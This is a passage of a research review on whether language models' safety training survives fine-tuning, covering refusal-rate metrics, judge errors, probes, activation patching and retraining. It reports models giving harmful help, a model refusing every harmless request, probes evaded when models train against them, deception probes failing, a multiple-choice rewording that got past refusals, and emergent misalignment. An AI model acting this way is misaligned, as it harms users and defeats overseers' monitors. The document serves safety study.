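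One model, asked for a program to steal a company's data, repeated the request and added that this "is highly illegal and unethical". That answer matches nothing on the list of refusal phrases, but it doesn't help with the theft. Lee and colleagues examined 535 such answers. Only one was garbled, and 360 contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. Most of their models had trained on harmful examples, so safe answers without refusal wording may be more or less common after harmless fine-tuning.

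A graded score can show differences that the ASR does not. Wang, Hu and colleagues calculated the ASR with a phrase list and had a second model rate each answer from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit harmful help. Two of their fine-tuned models had ASRs of 95% and 96%, but the first averaged 2.43 on the harm scale and the second 1.90.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also trained a model to give the same refusal to every instruction in its data. Its ASR was 0%, a perfect score, but it refused all 200 harmless requests in a separate test. A rising refusal rate after fine-tuning therefore needs as much checking as a falling one.

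### Broken answers

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks. One dataset, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. Models trained on it often answered everything with a single letter afterward, including requests for help with crimes. Llama Guard marked many of these answers unsafe.

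Another model, trained on true-or-false questions, replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard classified the reply as unsafe too. Such errors can change the score substantially. The larger Qwen model's harmfulness rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after it trained on ARC, and the researchers attribute such swings to incoherent answers and unreliable judgements.

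They recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. For an answer of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token))

where p(token) is the probability that some reference model gives each token after the ones before it. Fluent text has low perplexity and garbled text has high perplexity. Lee and colleagues build this into their main measure. They count an answer as a coherent refusal only if refusal wording appears in its first 400 characters and its perplexity under the original model is below 50. The check does miss some broken text, because a model that repeats one phrase endlessly is very predictable.

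A one-letter answer to an open-ended request is harmless, but that doesn't make the model safe. If a developer uses it for multiple-choice questions, it may give a correct and useful answer to a harmful one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite other work in which rewriting harmful requests as multiple-choice questions systematically got past refusals. They suggest rewriting the safety test in the format the model will be used with.

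### Mistakes by the judge

People can check a judge by reading the same answers. *SARSteer* (2025) did this for 500 answers from models that take audio as well as text. The judge marked 226 answers unsafe, and people agreed on 183 of them. The other 43 all began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless material, such as why the request was dangerous or how to prevent the harm. Among the 274 answers that the judge had passed, people found only three that were unsafe.

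With p for the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, and m for the share of unflagged answers that are,

true rate = ASR × p + (1 − ASR) × m

In this sample the correction is modest, from the judge's ASR of 45.2% to a true rate of 37.2%, but p can be far lower. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. Many of the requests came from automated methods for getting past a model's defences, which can produce strange answers, so a judge may make fewer errors on plain requests. Nobody labelled the answers that the judge had passed, so m is unknown.

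*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers. This is a particular problem for before-and-after comparisons, because fine-tuning changes how a model writes. If p differs between the original and the fine-tuned model, the ASR can change even if the true rate does not.

Judge error alone is unlikely to explain the largest rises. If only 22% of the fine-tuned Llama model's flagged answers were really harmful, as in that difficult sample, its true rate of harmful answers would still be at least 16%. That is more than twice the original model's 6.2%, even if all of the original model's flagged answers were harmful.

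### Results that depend on the run, the benchmark and the judge

The same model's score can also change from one run to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models repeatedly on the same harmful prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict flipped on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. Fraser and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that scolded the user for requesting racist abuse in one run and wrote the abuse in another.

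Fine-tuning involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 answers on their benchmark of 440 requests. A fall of a few percentage points in the refusal rate from a single run therefore shows very little.

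The choice of requests can matter more than either source of chance. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the original Llama model had an ASR of 6.2% on the HEx-PHI benchmark but about 55% on StrongReject, before any fine-tuning. The version with 10,000 extra safety examples had an ASR of 9.5% on StrongReject, which rose to 53% after the harmless fine-tuning. This fine-tuned version was far worse than the original model on HEx-PHI but slightly better on StrongReject. On both benchmarks, its ASR was much higher than it had been just before the harmless fine-tuning, and this comparison isolates the effect of the harmless data.

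Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar reversal in Llama-3.1-8B after training on maths problems. The trained model scored as safer than the original on one set of requests and less safe on another. Two judges also gave opposite trends for their smallest model. As training went on, Llama Guard flagged fewer harmful answers, while a judge of compliance counted more fulfilled requests.

### Whether a refusal is a marker or the protection itself

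A refusal is itself the protective act, so a refusal rate is more like a vaccine's observed efficacy in a sample of exposures than an antibody level. The attack success rate (ASR) is similar to the attack rate in epidemiology, which is the share of exposed people who fall ill, except that the exposures are harmful requests.

To calculate efficacy as in a vaccine trial, researchers would also need the ASR of a control model that never had safety training. If such a version of Llama gave unsafe answers to 90% of the test requests (an invented figure), safety training would have had an efficacy of 93% in the original model and 16% after fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples.

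The comparison with hepatitis B fails mainly here. The nurse's low antibody level doesn't show whether memory cells would respond to the virus, because the blood test doesn't expose them to it. A model that has just answered 300 harmful requests had a chance to refuse each one. It may still have some capacity to refuse, but that capacity did not protect anyone in those cases.

But the people who run these tests rarely care about those 300 requests. They want to know how the model will respond to other requests, in other languages, in long conversations and at other settings. For all of these, the refusal rate is a doubtful marker. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only in English and warn that fine-tuning may affect safety differently in other languages. Fraser and colleagues advise testing at every generation setting that users can choose, because they found somewhat higher harmfulness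 in their Llama models at a higher temperature.

Even for the test requests, an "unsafe" verdict is partly a proxy for harm. The people who labelled answers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated the model's willingness to help, not whether its instructions would work. A badly damaged model may be willing to explain how to commit a crime but get most of the steps wrong.

Both views seem right, and together they make a low refusal rate more informative than a high one. If a model fluently answers half of a set of plain harmful requests, its protection has failed for those requests, and probably for similar ones from real users, so a low rate is close to a measure of the outcome itself. A high rate is only a marker, because a model that refuses the whole set may still answer requests unlike those in it. With hepatitis B antibody, the low reading is the ambiguous one instead.

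### Which falls mean lost protection

The cause of a fall can usually be found by reading a sample of the answers, measuring their perplexity and comparing two judges.

| What has happened | What testers would see | What it means for protection |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives harmful help | Fluent answers that people also rate harmful, in repeated runs | Lost for requests of that kind |
| The style of answer has changed | Fewer refusal phrases, but harm ratings stay low | Held on the tested requests |
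| The output is broken | One-letter or garbled answers, often with high perplexity | Unknown until testers use a format the model can answer |
| The judge is wrong | People disagree with the judge, or a second judge finds no change | Unknown until people have relabelled a sample |

The collapse in Guo and colleagues' models belongs mostly in the first row. Their judge read the answers rather than just counting phrases, the rise in unsafe verdicts is too large for plausible judge error to explain, and with LoRA the rise appeared in models that still did well on exams. Some of the unsafe verdicts after full fine-tuning may belong in the third row, because general ability fell so far. The rise in the larger Qwen model after training on one-letter answers also belongs in the third row, even though its harmfulness rate was five times the original. A drop in refusals that appears only in a phrase-list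 count could belong in any row, so a developer would need to read the answers before deciding that the model needs more safety training.

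## What probes and other internal readings show after fine-tuning

A model that answers harmful requests may still process them differently from harmless ones. Refusal rates can't show this because they measure only the final answers, so researchers examine the model's activations, much as Khatami and colleagues counted memory B cells in children's blood instead of waiting for cases of meningococcal disease. After fine-tuning that nearly eliminates refusal, a simple classifier can usually still use the activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Whether this ability is left over from safety training is much less clear, and the best available control suggests that most of it isn't.

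### Training a probe and reusing it

To train a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects a few hundred prompts labelled harmful or harmless and runs the model on each one. The researcher then uses the activations a at a chosen layer and token (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B) to fit the weights w and offset b in the probe formula given earlier. The score w · a + b tends to be positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones. The natural threshold is 0, which corresponds to an estimated probability of one half that the prompt is harmful.

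Freezing the probe means keeping w and b unchanged. The researcher fine-tunes the model, runs prompts through it again and applies the old w and b to the new activations. If the scores still separate the two kinds of prompt, the fine-tuned model must represent the difference in much the same way as before.

Fitting a new probe to the fine-tuned model is a weaker test, since it can succeed even if a different representation has replaced the old one. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fitted separate probes to three code-writing models before and after harmful fine-tuning. AUROC stayed above 0.97 in the late layers of all three. The paper concludes only that information about harmfulness remains readable, not that the original safety mechanism is intact.

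### Good ranking with a bad threshold

Suppose a frozen probe gives harmful prompts an average score of +2 and harmless ones an average of −2, and that both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For two such curves,

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here d is 4, so AUROC is 0.998. With a threshold of 0, the probe classifies 97.7% of prompts correctly.

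If fine-tuning then lowers every score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. They are still 4 apart, so the probe ranks prompts as well as before and AUROC is still 0.998. But only 16% of harmful prompts now score above 0, so the probe misses about five out of six. Practically all harmless prompts score below 0. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is (0.16 + 1.00) / 2, or about 58%.

Something close to this happens in real models. Lee and colleagues fitted probes to six safety-trained models, froze the probes, and trained the models on harmful data until they almost never refused. They tested 72 combinations, covering four layers in each model and three training runs. AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, but in 49 of the 72 combinations the old threshold was at most 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was generally lower where the probe scores had moved further.

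If fine-tuning has only shifted the scores, a new threshold should restore accuracy, and it can be set using harmless prompts alone. In the invented example, 5% of harmless prompts score above −3.36 after the shift, and a threshold placed there catches 99% of the harmful ones. Lee and colleagues had less success with this method. On Llama, it improved accuracy in eight of twelve combinations of layer and run but reduced it in the other four, so fine-tuning must have done more than shift the scores.

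A laboratory would have a similar problem if its antibody assay drifted out of calibration. The assay might still rank blood samples correctly, but a reading of 10 mIU/mL would no longer correspond to the same antibody level. A probe score that has fallen below its old threshold is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost anything, and a high AUROC doesn't show that a monitor using the old threshold still works.

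### Harmfulness and refusal are different readings

What a probe measures depends on which token it reads. A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction to mark the end of the user's turn. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

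To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the model's internal representations of accepted harmful instructions were closer to those of other harmful instructions. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those of accepted harmless instructions. Harmfulness can therefore be read at the earlier token, and the coming refusal at the later one. The template tokens after the instruction seem to matter for refusal itself, because models refused fewer harmful instructions without them.

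At each position, the difference between the two clusters' averages gives a direction in activation space. According to Zhao and colleagues' slides, the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular (about 84° apart).

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

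A commenter on Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong post objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers accepted that the refusal direction may be shallow, working mainly by making refusal-like words more likely. This weakens the claim that the direction represents a decision to refuse, but not the finding that the harmfulness direction has a different effect.

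Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. The models stopped refusing, but they report "minimal impact" on the harmfulness reading, and they propose using that reading as a filter. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation between harmfulness and refusal, and trains models to couple the two directions.

Harmfulness probes and refusal probes are therefore different markers and are not interchangeable. The harmfulness reading survives fine-tuning, but it describes the request. The refusal reading predicts the model's response and changes with it, so it adds little to a refusal test.

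### The same signal without any safety training

Lee and colleagues tested three pretrained models, which had learned to predict text but received no safety training, as a control for the harmfulness signal in their safety-trained versions. They gave both versions the same input tokens and fitted a new probe to each. The probes scored between 0.907 and 0.944 on the pretrained models and between 0.946 and 0.976 on the safety-trained ones.

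The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the range over layers and training runs. The last row shows how well a classifier does if it only counts the words in the prompt.

| What the researchers tested | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model, fresh probe | 0.915–0.944 |
| Safety-trained model, fresh probe | 0.958–0.973 |
| After harmful fine-tuning, frozen probe, prompts used to fit it | 0.892–0.997 |
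| After harmful fine-tuning, frozen probe, new prompts | 0.824–0.942 |
| Word counts only | 0.834–0.846 (0.813 on the new prompts) |

The scores of 0.892 to 0.997 are weaker evidence that something important survived than they appear, because a model that had never learned to refuse would have scored nearly as high. Lee and colleagues therefore attribute the surviving separation to pretraining. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested the frozen probe on the same 400 prompts they had fitted it to. On new prompts, the lowest score was barely higher than the score from counting words.

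Safety training did raise AUROC, by 0.026 to 0.043 at every layer tested. AUROC understates differences near the top of its scale, so it helps to convert it to d with the formula above. At one middle layer of Llama, d was 2.25 standard deviations for the pretrained model (AUROC 0.944) and 2.70 for the safety-trained model (0.972). If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about five sixths of the separation at that layer was there before safety training. To find out whether the remaining sixth survives fine-tuning, researchers would have to fit fresh probes to all three versions of the model and compare them on the same unseen prompts.

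A harmfulness probe is much more like a hypothetical antibody assay that barely separates vaccinated from unvaccinated people than like the memory-cell count in Khatami and colleagues' trial. If the assay came out positive in 96% of vaccinated people and 92% of unvaccinated people, a positive result in the nurse fifteen years later would be almost no evidence that the vaccine was still working, since it would multiply the odds by only 96/92, or 1.04. The memory-cell count was far more informative, because the median count among children who had received no early doses was zero.

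Pretraining does give a model some exposure, though. Its training data probably included many refusals and warnings from the internet, just as an unvaccinated child may have met the bacterium. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* cites earlier work that found structure related to refusal in pretrained models. The signal is still a poor marker of safety training, but this early exposure explains why a model can represent harmfulness well and still be bad at refusing.

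### When the direction rotates

Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts, as well as shift the scores along it. In that paper, Marios Tsatsos fitted probes to four pretrained models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's written solutions. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°.

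If rotation by an angle θ were the only change and the two groups of scores were simple bell curves, a frozen probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. A 35° rotation would leave 82% of the separation and lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.85. The measured changes in AUROC were smaller, ranging from −0.011 to +0.027. One reason may be that a probe's score depends only on movement along its direction w, so part of the rotation can happen in directions that don't affect the score.

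Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and in the reasoning models they generally rotated about as much as the harm direction. The rotation therefore didn't show a change specific to safety, and anyone who used the angle as a marker of lost safety training would raise a false alarm over an ordinary effect of further training.

All eight successors had been given chat or reasoning training, and none had had refusal removed. These results therefore show how well probes work after a change of model, but they are not evidence about lost protection. They fit the pretraining explanation, because a probe fitted before any safety training worked as well or slightly better on most of the chat models.

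The probes also reacted to prompts that merely sound dangerous. Tsatsos trained them on a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. On this set, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts, 59% to 81% of the toxic ones and at most 3% of everyday instructions. With the threshold set to flag 90% of unsafe prompts in the first set, they flagged only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts from other sources.

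An antibody assay with this fault would react to a harmless relative of the virus. Part of the signal was present before safety training, and part of it isn't about harm, so developers have two reasons to be cautious when using it to check whether safety training has survived.

### A refusal signal that loses to compliance

Guo and colleagues looked for refusal rather than harmfulness, and in models damaged by harmless data. From the layer-by-layer word scores described earlier, read at the point where the answer begins, they calculated a margin at each layer ℓ,

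m(ℓ) = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

which is positive when refusal is ahead. In their safety-trained Llama, the margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples it never did, because compliance outweighed a refusal score that was still rising.

The falling margin is solid evidence because it matches the model's behaviour. The surviving refusal signal is harder to interpret. The model's output depends only on the differences between words' scores, and the refusal score might be rising along with all the others. The comparison was also only between the safety-trained model and its fine-tuned version. Taking the same readings from a pretrained model would show whether refusal scores rise in the late layers even without safety training.

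Guo and colleagues' other measurement concerns how sensitive refusal is to small changes in the weights. For each harmful prompt they took g, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct refusal, which says how that log-probability changes as each weight changes. Over N prompts they formed

F = (1/N) × Σ g gᵀ

and used the largest eigenvalue of F as the "sharpness", a measure of sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. They did this for each block of weights separately. Safety training had cut the sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After the 100 harmless examples, it rose 11.2-fold in one block of the last layer. In a separate model that the researchers had trained on science questions, the equivalent figure for correct answers rose only 1.2-fold.

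They take this as support for their view that fine-tuning disrupts the late steps leading to a refusal. But some of the rise in sharpness could be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. When a model is almost certain to give a particular refusal, the gradient of that refusal's log-probability is close to zero, because the probability can barely rise further. Once the model stops refusing, the gradient grows. This wouldn't explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers, so the measurement does seem to give some indication of where the change is concentrated.

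### What a transplant from a healthy model can prove

Readings of this kind are only correlations. To test causes, researchers copy activations from one model into another while both process the same prompt, a method called activation patching. Guo and colleagues measured the result as

effect(ℓ) = (m_patched − m_recipient) / (m_donor − m_recipient)

so that 0 means the patch at layer ℓ did nothing and 1 means that the recipient now has the donor's margin. When they copied the final-layer state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, it restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. The reverse patch pushed the healthy model's margin below zero.

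They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change, but the 96.9% doesn't establish this. Copying in a healthy final state will restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage is, because that state already contains the result of every earlier layer, and only a normalisation step and one matrix multiplication remain before the word scores. Lee and colleagues treat a last-layer patch as the ceiling for comparing other patches, which seems a better use of it.

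Patches at earlier layers are more informative because the damaged model's own later layers still have to turn the healthy state into a refusal. Such patches had less effect in Guo and colleagues' experiment, which is consistent with damage in the later layers. But the patches replaced the state at only one token, so the later layers could still use the damaged model's activations for the rest of the prompt.

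Lee and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with those of the healthy model, for the whole prompt and every word of the answer. In a Llama model that had stopped refusing after harmful fine-tuning, patching layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of requests. Patching layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%, and layer 18 on at least 90%, close to the healthy model's own rate. When they copied in activations from a harmless prompt as a control, refusal stayed near zero. The fine-tuned model's later layers could still produce a refusal when given healthy activations from halfway up.

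Lee and colleagues tested whether freezing the layers below that point would preserve safety training. They froze the lower 18 of Llama's 32 layers and repeated the harmful fine-tuning, and refusal again fell to 1% or less. In the new model, patches began to work only at layer 27 or 28, so the damage had moved to layers that were still free to change. The depth at which a patch works therefore describes one damaged model and does not show that safety is permanently stored in particular layers.

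A patch also supplies what the damaged model lacks, like the antibody transfers into macaques described earlier. If a macaque resists infection after a transfer, the antibody was enough to protect it and the rest of its immune system could use the antibody, but this doesn't show that the macaque had immune memory of its own. Patching similarly shows that a certain internal state is enough for refusal and that the remaining layers still respond to it. It can't show that the fine-tuned model can produce that state itself, as it would have to when a user sends a harmful request and there is no healthy model to copy from.

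When Lee and colleagues tried a simpler transplant, putting only the refusal direction back into the damaged layers of Llama, little refusal returned. This suggests that more than that one small component was missing.

### Training a model against its own probe

Developers can also use a probe's score as a training target, penalising the model whenever the probe detects harm. A marker may stop being useful once people optimise it, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows one way this happens. The experiments used a Llama model whose refusals had been removed and a Mistral model without a moderation mechanism. The probes scored the models' answers rather than the users' requests.

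When the researchers kept the probe frozen during training, the marker improved but the behaviour hardly did. The penalty fell to zero, while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for harmful and harmless answers had both fallen below the fixed threshold but could still be told apart, much as in the invented example with averages of +2 and −2.

Refitting the probe after every training step prevented this. Harmfulness then dropped substantially, though explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers. The models often changed the subject, gave useless instructions or produced broken text. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a food recipe. A newly fitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless answer of this kind.

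Fresh probes worked about equally well on models trained against frozen probes and models trained against updated ones. For Llama trained against a single linear probe, AUROC was 0.90 in both cases, although the model trained against the frozen probe still gave harmful help and the other gave much less. A reading that is the same for both models can't be a marker of protection, even if it is useful for finding harmful text.

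Probes can also lose accuracy when nobody trains against them. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained a small Gemma model to prefer less toxic replies. When an ordinary text classifier chose the preferred replies, probes that had played no part in training ended with an AUROC of 0.866, and freshly fitted probes with 0.770. When a single probe chose the replies, the AUROCs were 0.938 and 0.926. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by probe score creates pressure to preserve the relevant representation. Each result comes from a single noisy run, so the ordering may not replicate.

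The concern with deception detectors is that a model learns to hide its deception from them. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied this risk in a realistic coding task. A blog post, *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), reports a result from that paper in which no one penalised the model for triggering the detector. After ordinary training on the coding task, according to the post, the AUROC of deception probes from other domains fell from 0.991 to 0.376, which is worse than chance. Most of the harmfulness probes described above kept their ranking, but this result is a reason to recheck a frozen probe on freshly labelled examples after any substantial fine-tuning, even when the new data are unrelated to what the probe detects.

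## What quick recovery through retraining shows

Retraining might help separate what safety training added from what pretraining had already put there, which a probe reading can't easily do. If a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests starts again after a handful of examples, something from its safety training may have survived, much as a fast rise in antibody after a challenge dose shows that memory cells have survived. But a model with no safety training might learn to refuse just as quickly.

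### Ten examples of refusal

Guo and colleagues damaged Llama and Qwen models with 100 harmless examples, then brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0% by retraining them on ten safety examples. After damage with 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. The retraining went through the data five times in batches of eight, so ten examples meant only ten updates to the weights. The damage from 100 examples had taken 25 updates, at five times the learning rate.

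Guo and colleagues interpret the quick recovery as a sign that the model's internal knowledge of harm was intact. But some of the models that recovered had very little general ability, so relearning to refuse apparently doesn't require much of it. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, the Llama version with the most safety training scored 27.6% on the MMLU exam, little better than guessing. Fifty safety examples restored its refusals, but its exam score was still only 28.1%.

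The retraining also had side effects. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same Llama model's score fell from 66% to 56%, and the matching Qwen model's fell from 79% to 66%. The tests after recovery covered harmful requests and exam questions but not harmless requests that sound alarming, so they could not show whether the models now refused too much.

### A savings score

In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory by relearning lists of syllables that he could no longer recite. The time he saved compared with the first learning showed how much he had retained. A similar score for a language model would be

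S = 1 − n_damaged / n_control

where n_damaged is the number of examples that restores refusal in the fine-tuned model, and n_control is the number that a never-trained control needs to reach the same refusal rate.

Suppose the damaged model needs 10 examples. If the control needs 200, S is 0.95, and the earlier safety training has cut the number of examples needed by 95%. If the control also needs 10, S is 0, and the quick recovery is no evidence that anything survived. If the control needs only 5, S is −1, and the model's history has made refusal harder to learn.

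Guo and colleagues did not run this control. All their models started from chat versions that the developers had already trained for safety, so their results are compatible with a saving of 95% or with none.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text instead of answering questions, so to use one as a fair control, researchers would first have to teach it to follow instructions, using data with the refusals removed. They would then give it the same harmless fine-tuning as the safety-trained model and train it on the same refusals.

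Models without safety training exist inside companies. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its developers filtered refusals out of its training data and then rewarded it for answering every query. Because that reward taught the model not to refuse, it is an imperfect control. It would probably need more examples to learn to refuse than a model that had not been trained either way, so S would be too high.

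Testing a model only at the end of retraining could hide the difference between memory and fresh learning, as a late blood sample could after a challenge dose. If the damaged model recovers after two updates and the control after nine, both look fully recovered after ten. Testing after every update would show that the damaged model recovered sooner.

Models are easier to test than people in one respect. A challenge dose affects any later test of the same person, but researchers can run each recovery test on a fresh copy of the model.

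### Training, reversing and training again

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) came closest to a savings test in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They taught pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to follow ordinary instructions. Then they trained the models on safe answers to harmful requests for varying numbers of steps, on unsafe answers until the effect of that training had gone, and on safe answers again. They left Qwen3-8B out of the safety tests because even its "base" release had already had some safety training, so a "base" model may not be a suitable control.

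Models with different histories might relearn at different speeds only because they start from different safety scores. To prevent this, the researchers began the last stage from checkpoints whose scores were as close as possible to the score before any safety training.

The longer a model's first safety training had lasted, the faster it relearned. The researchers describe relearning as substantially faster than the first learning, so S would be above zero. They found the same pattern in models trained to write positive or negative film reviews and in models trained into broad bad behaviour. A model corrected after behaving badly may therefore return to that behaviour quickly too.

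Their theory suggests what might survive. Take the first word of an answer, and suppose that safe and unsafe answers never begin with the same word. In the simplest version of the theory, one small step of training changes the probability s of a safe answer in proportion to

s(1 − s) × [Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ − sΣaᵢ² + (1 − s)Σbᵢ²]

Here aᵢ is the share of the model's safe answers that begin with word i, bᵢ is the same share for its unsafe answers, and pᵢ is the share in the new training data. The first sum is the pull of the new data, or what the researchers call the driving force. The other two terms are a rebound force, which pushes the model back from whichever state it is in.

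Suppose a model gives safe answers to 10% of harmful requests, and 30% of those answers begin with "Sorry". After safety training and its reversal, the model again gives safe answers to 10%, but now 90% of them begin with "Sorry". If every example in the retraining data begins with "Sorry", the driving force is 0.9 instead of 0.3. The original and reversed models would have the same refusal rate, but the reversed model would initially learn from the retraining data about three times as fast.

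The model does recover faster, but this may be because it kept a strong preference for one way of phrasing refusals, without keeping any better sense of when to refuse. Retraining on refusals phrased in an unfamiliar way would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The result also may not carry over to harmless fine-tuning, because the researchers reversed the training with unsafe answers. Models with a longer first stage had seen more harmful requests, so some of the speed-up may come from familiarity with such prompts. The main results are curves for fairly small models and small datasets, and the researchers present them as consistent with their theory, not as a measurement of the forces it proposes.

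### The pull back towards pretraining

A different theory, called elasticity, predicts that little of the alignment training should survive further training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model trained further tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, because there is far more pretraining data than alignment data.

The paper's main theorem treats a model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it compactly. It involves three datasets: a huge one for pretraining, a small one for alignment and a tiny one for later fine-tuning. As the fine-tuning data grow, the model fits both older datasets less well. If the pretraining data are k times the size of the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant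 factor. With 100,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, it would worsen roughly 100,000 times as fast.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the weaker spring stretches further:

k₁ × Δl₁ = k₂ × Δl₂

Dataset size takes the place of stiffness k, and the change in the model's fit takes the place of the stretch Δl.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions, including a particular statistical distribution for the data. It also describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, whereas real training goes through them in order. The order matters a great deal, as the collapse after 100 harmless examples shows. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to expect fragile alignment than as a way to calculate how fast alignment will fail.

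To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints of each model during training, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). Loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so some of the difference may not reflect a pull towards pretraining.

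Their evidence for rebound is stronger. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. A higher starting point could explain the faster fall, but not the lower final scores. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

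If a model returned completely to its pretrained state, relearning would be no easier than learning the first time, and S would be zero. Huang and colleagues' relearning results are evidence against a complete return. In their experiments, models with equal safety scores still differed according to how long their first safety training had lasted, and they note that elasticity doesn't explain this. A partial return is compatible with both sets of results, since a model can lose most of its safe behaviour but keep a trace that speeds relearning.

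Huang and colleagues also retested the rebound and found that their models reverted quickly however long the first training had been, so the length of training made less difference than elasticity predicts. The variety of the safe answers mattered more. Models trained on one fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later data were harmless. By their formula, a model also relearns a narrow set of refusals faster than a varied one if the retraining uses the same words. Very fast recovery might therefore be a sign that the original safety training was brittle.

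Other tests partly support elasticity. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples and measured how far each had moved from its aligned and pretrained versions. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. Examples that required large changes to the weights moved both models closer to their pretrained versions than more typical examples did. Many of these examples were questions with very short answers, where the chat model would have written longer ones.

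But even after training on the most damaging examples, the Llama model was still closer to its aligned version (a distance of 0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51). The Qwen model was closer to its pretrained version (0.14) than to its aligned one (0.25). Bach and colleagues also checked whether the damaging examples pushed the weights back along the path alignment had taken. They found only modest correlations, from 0.18 to 0.41, and only in the last layer.

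### Realigning a broadly misaligned model

Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, after GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. This differs from a loss of refusals, because the test questions are mostly innocent and a misaligned model may still refuse openly harmful requests.

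Wang and colleagues found that the misalignment is easy to reverse. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned, which came from one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

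Secure code contains nothing about robbing banks or seizing power, so these examples can't have taught the model better behaviour one topic at a time. The model must already have been able to behave well, and the new data brought that behaviour back. That ability may not have come from safety training. The helpful-only GPT-4o had no training in refusal, yet it wasn't broadly misaligned before the researchers fine-tuned it on bad advice. Its good behaviour on most of these questions probably came from pretraining and from learning to be a helpful assistant. The researchers don't report how quickly secure code would realign that version.

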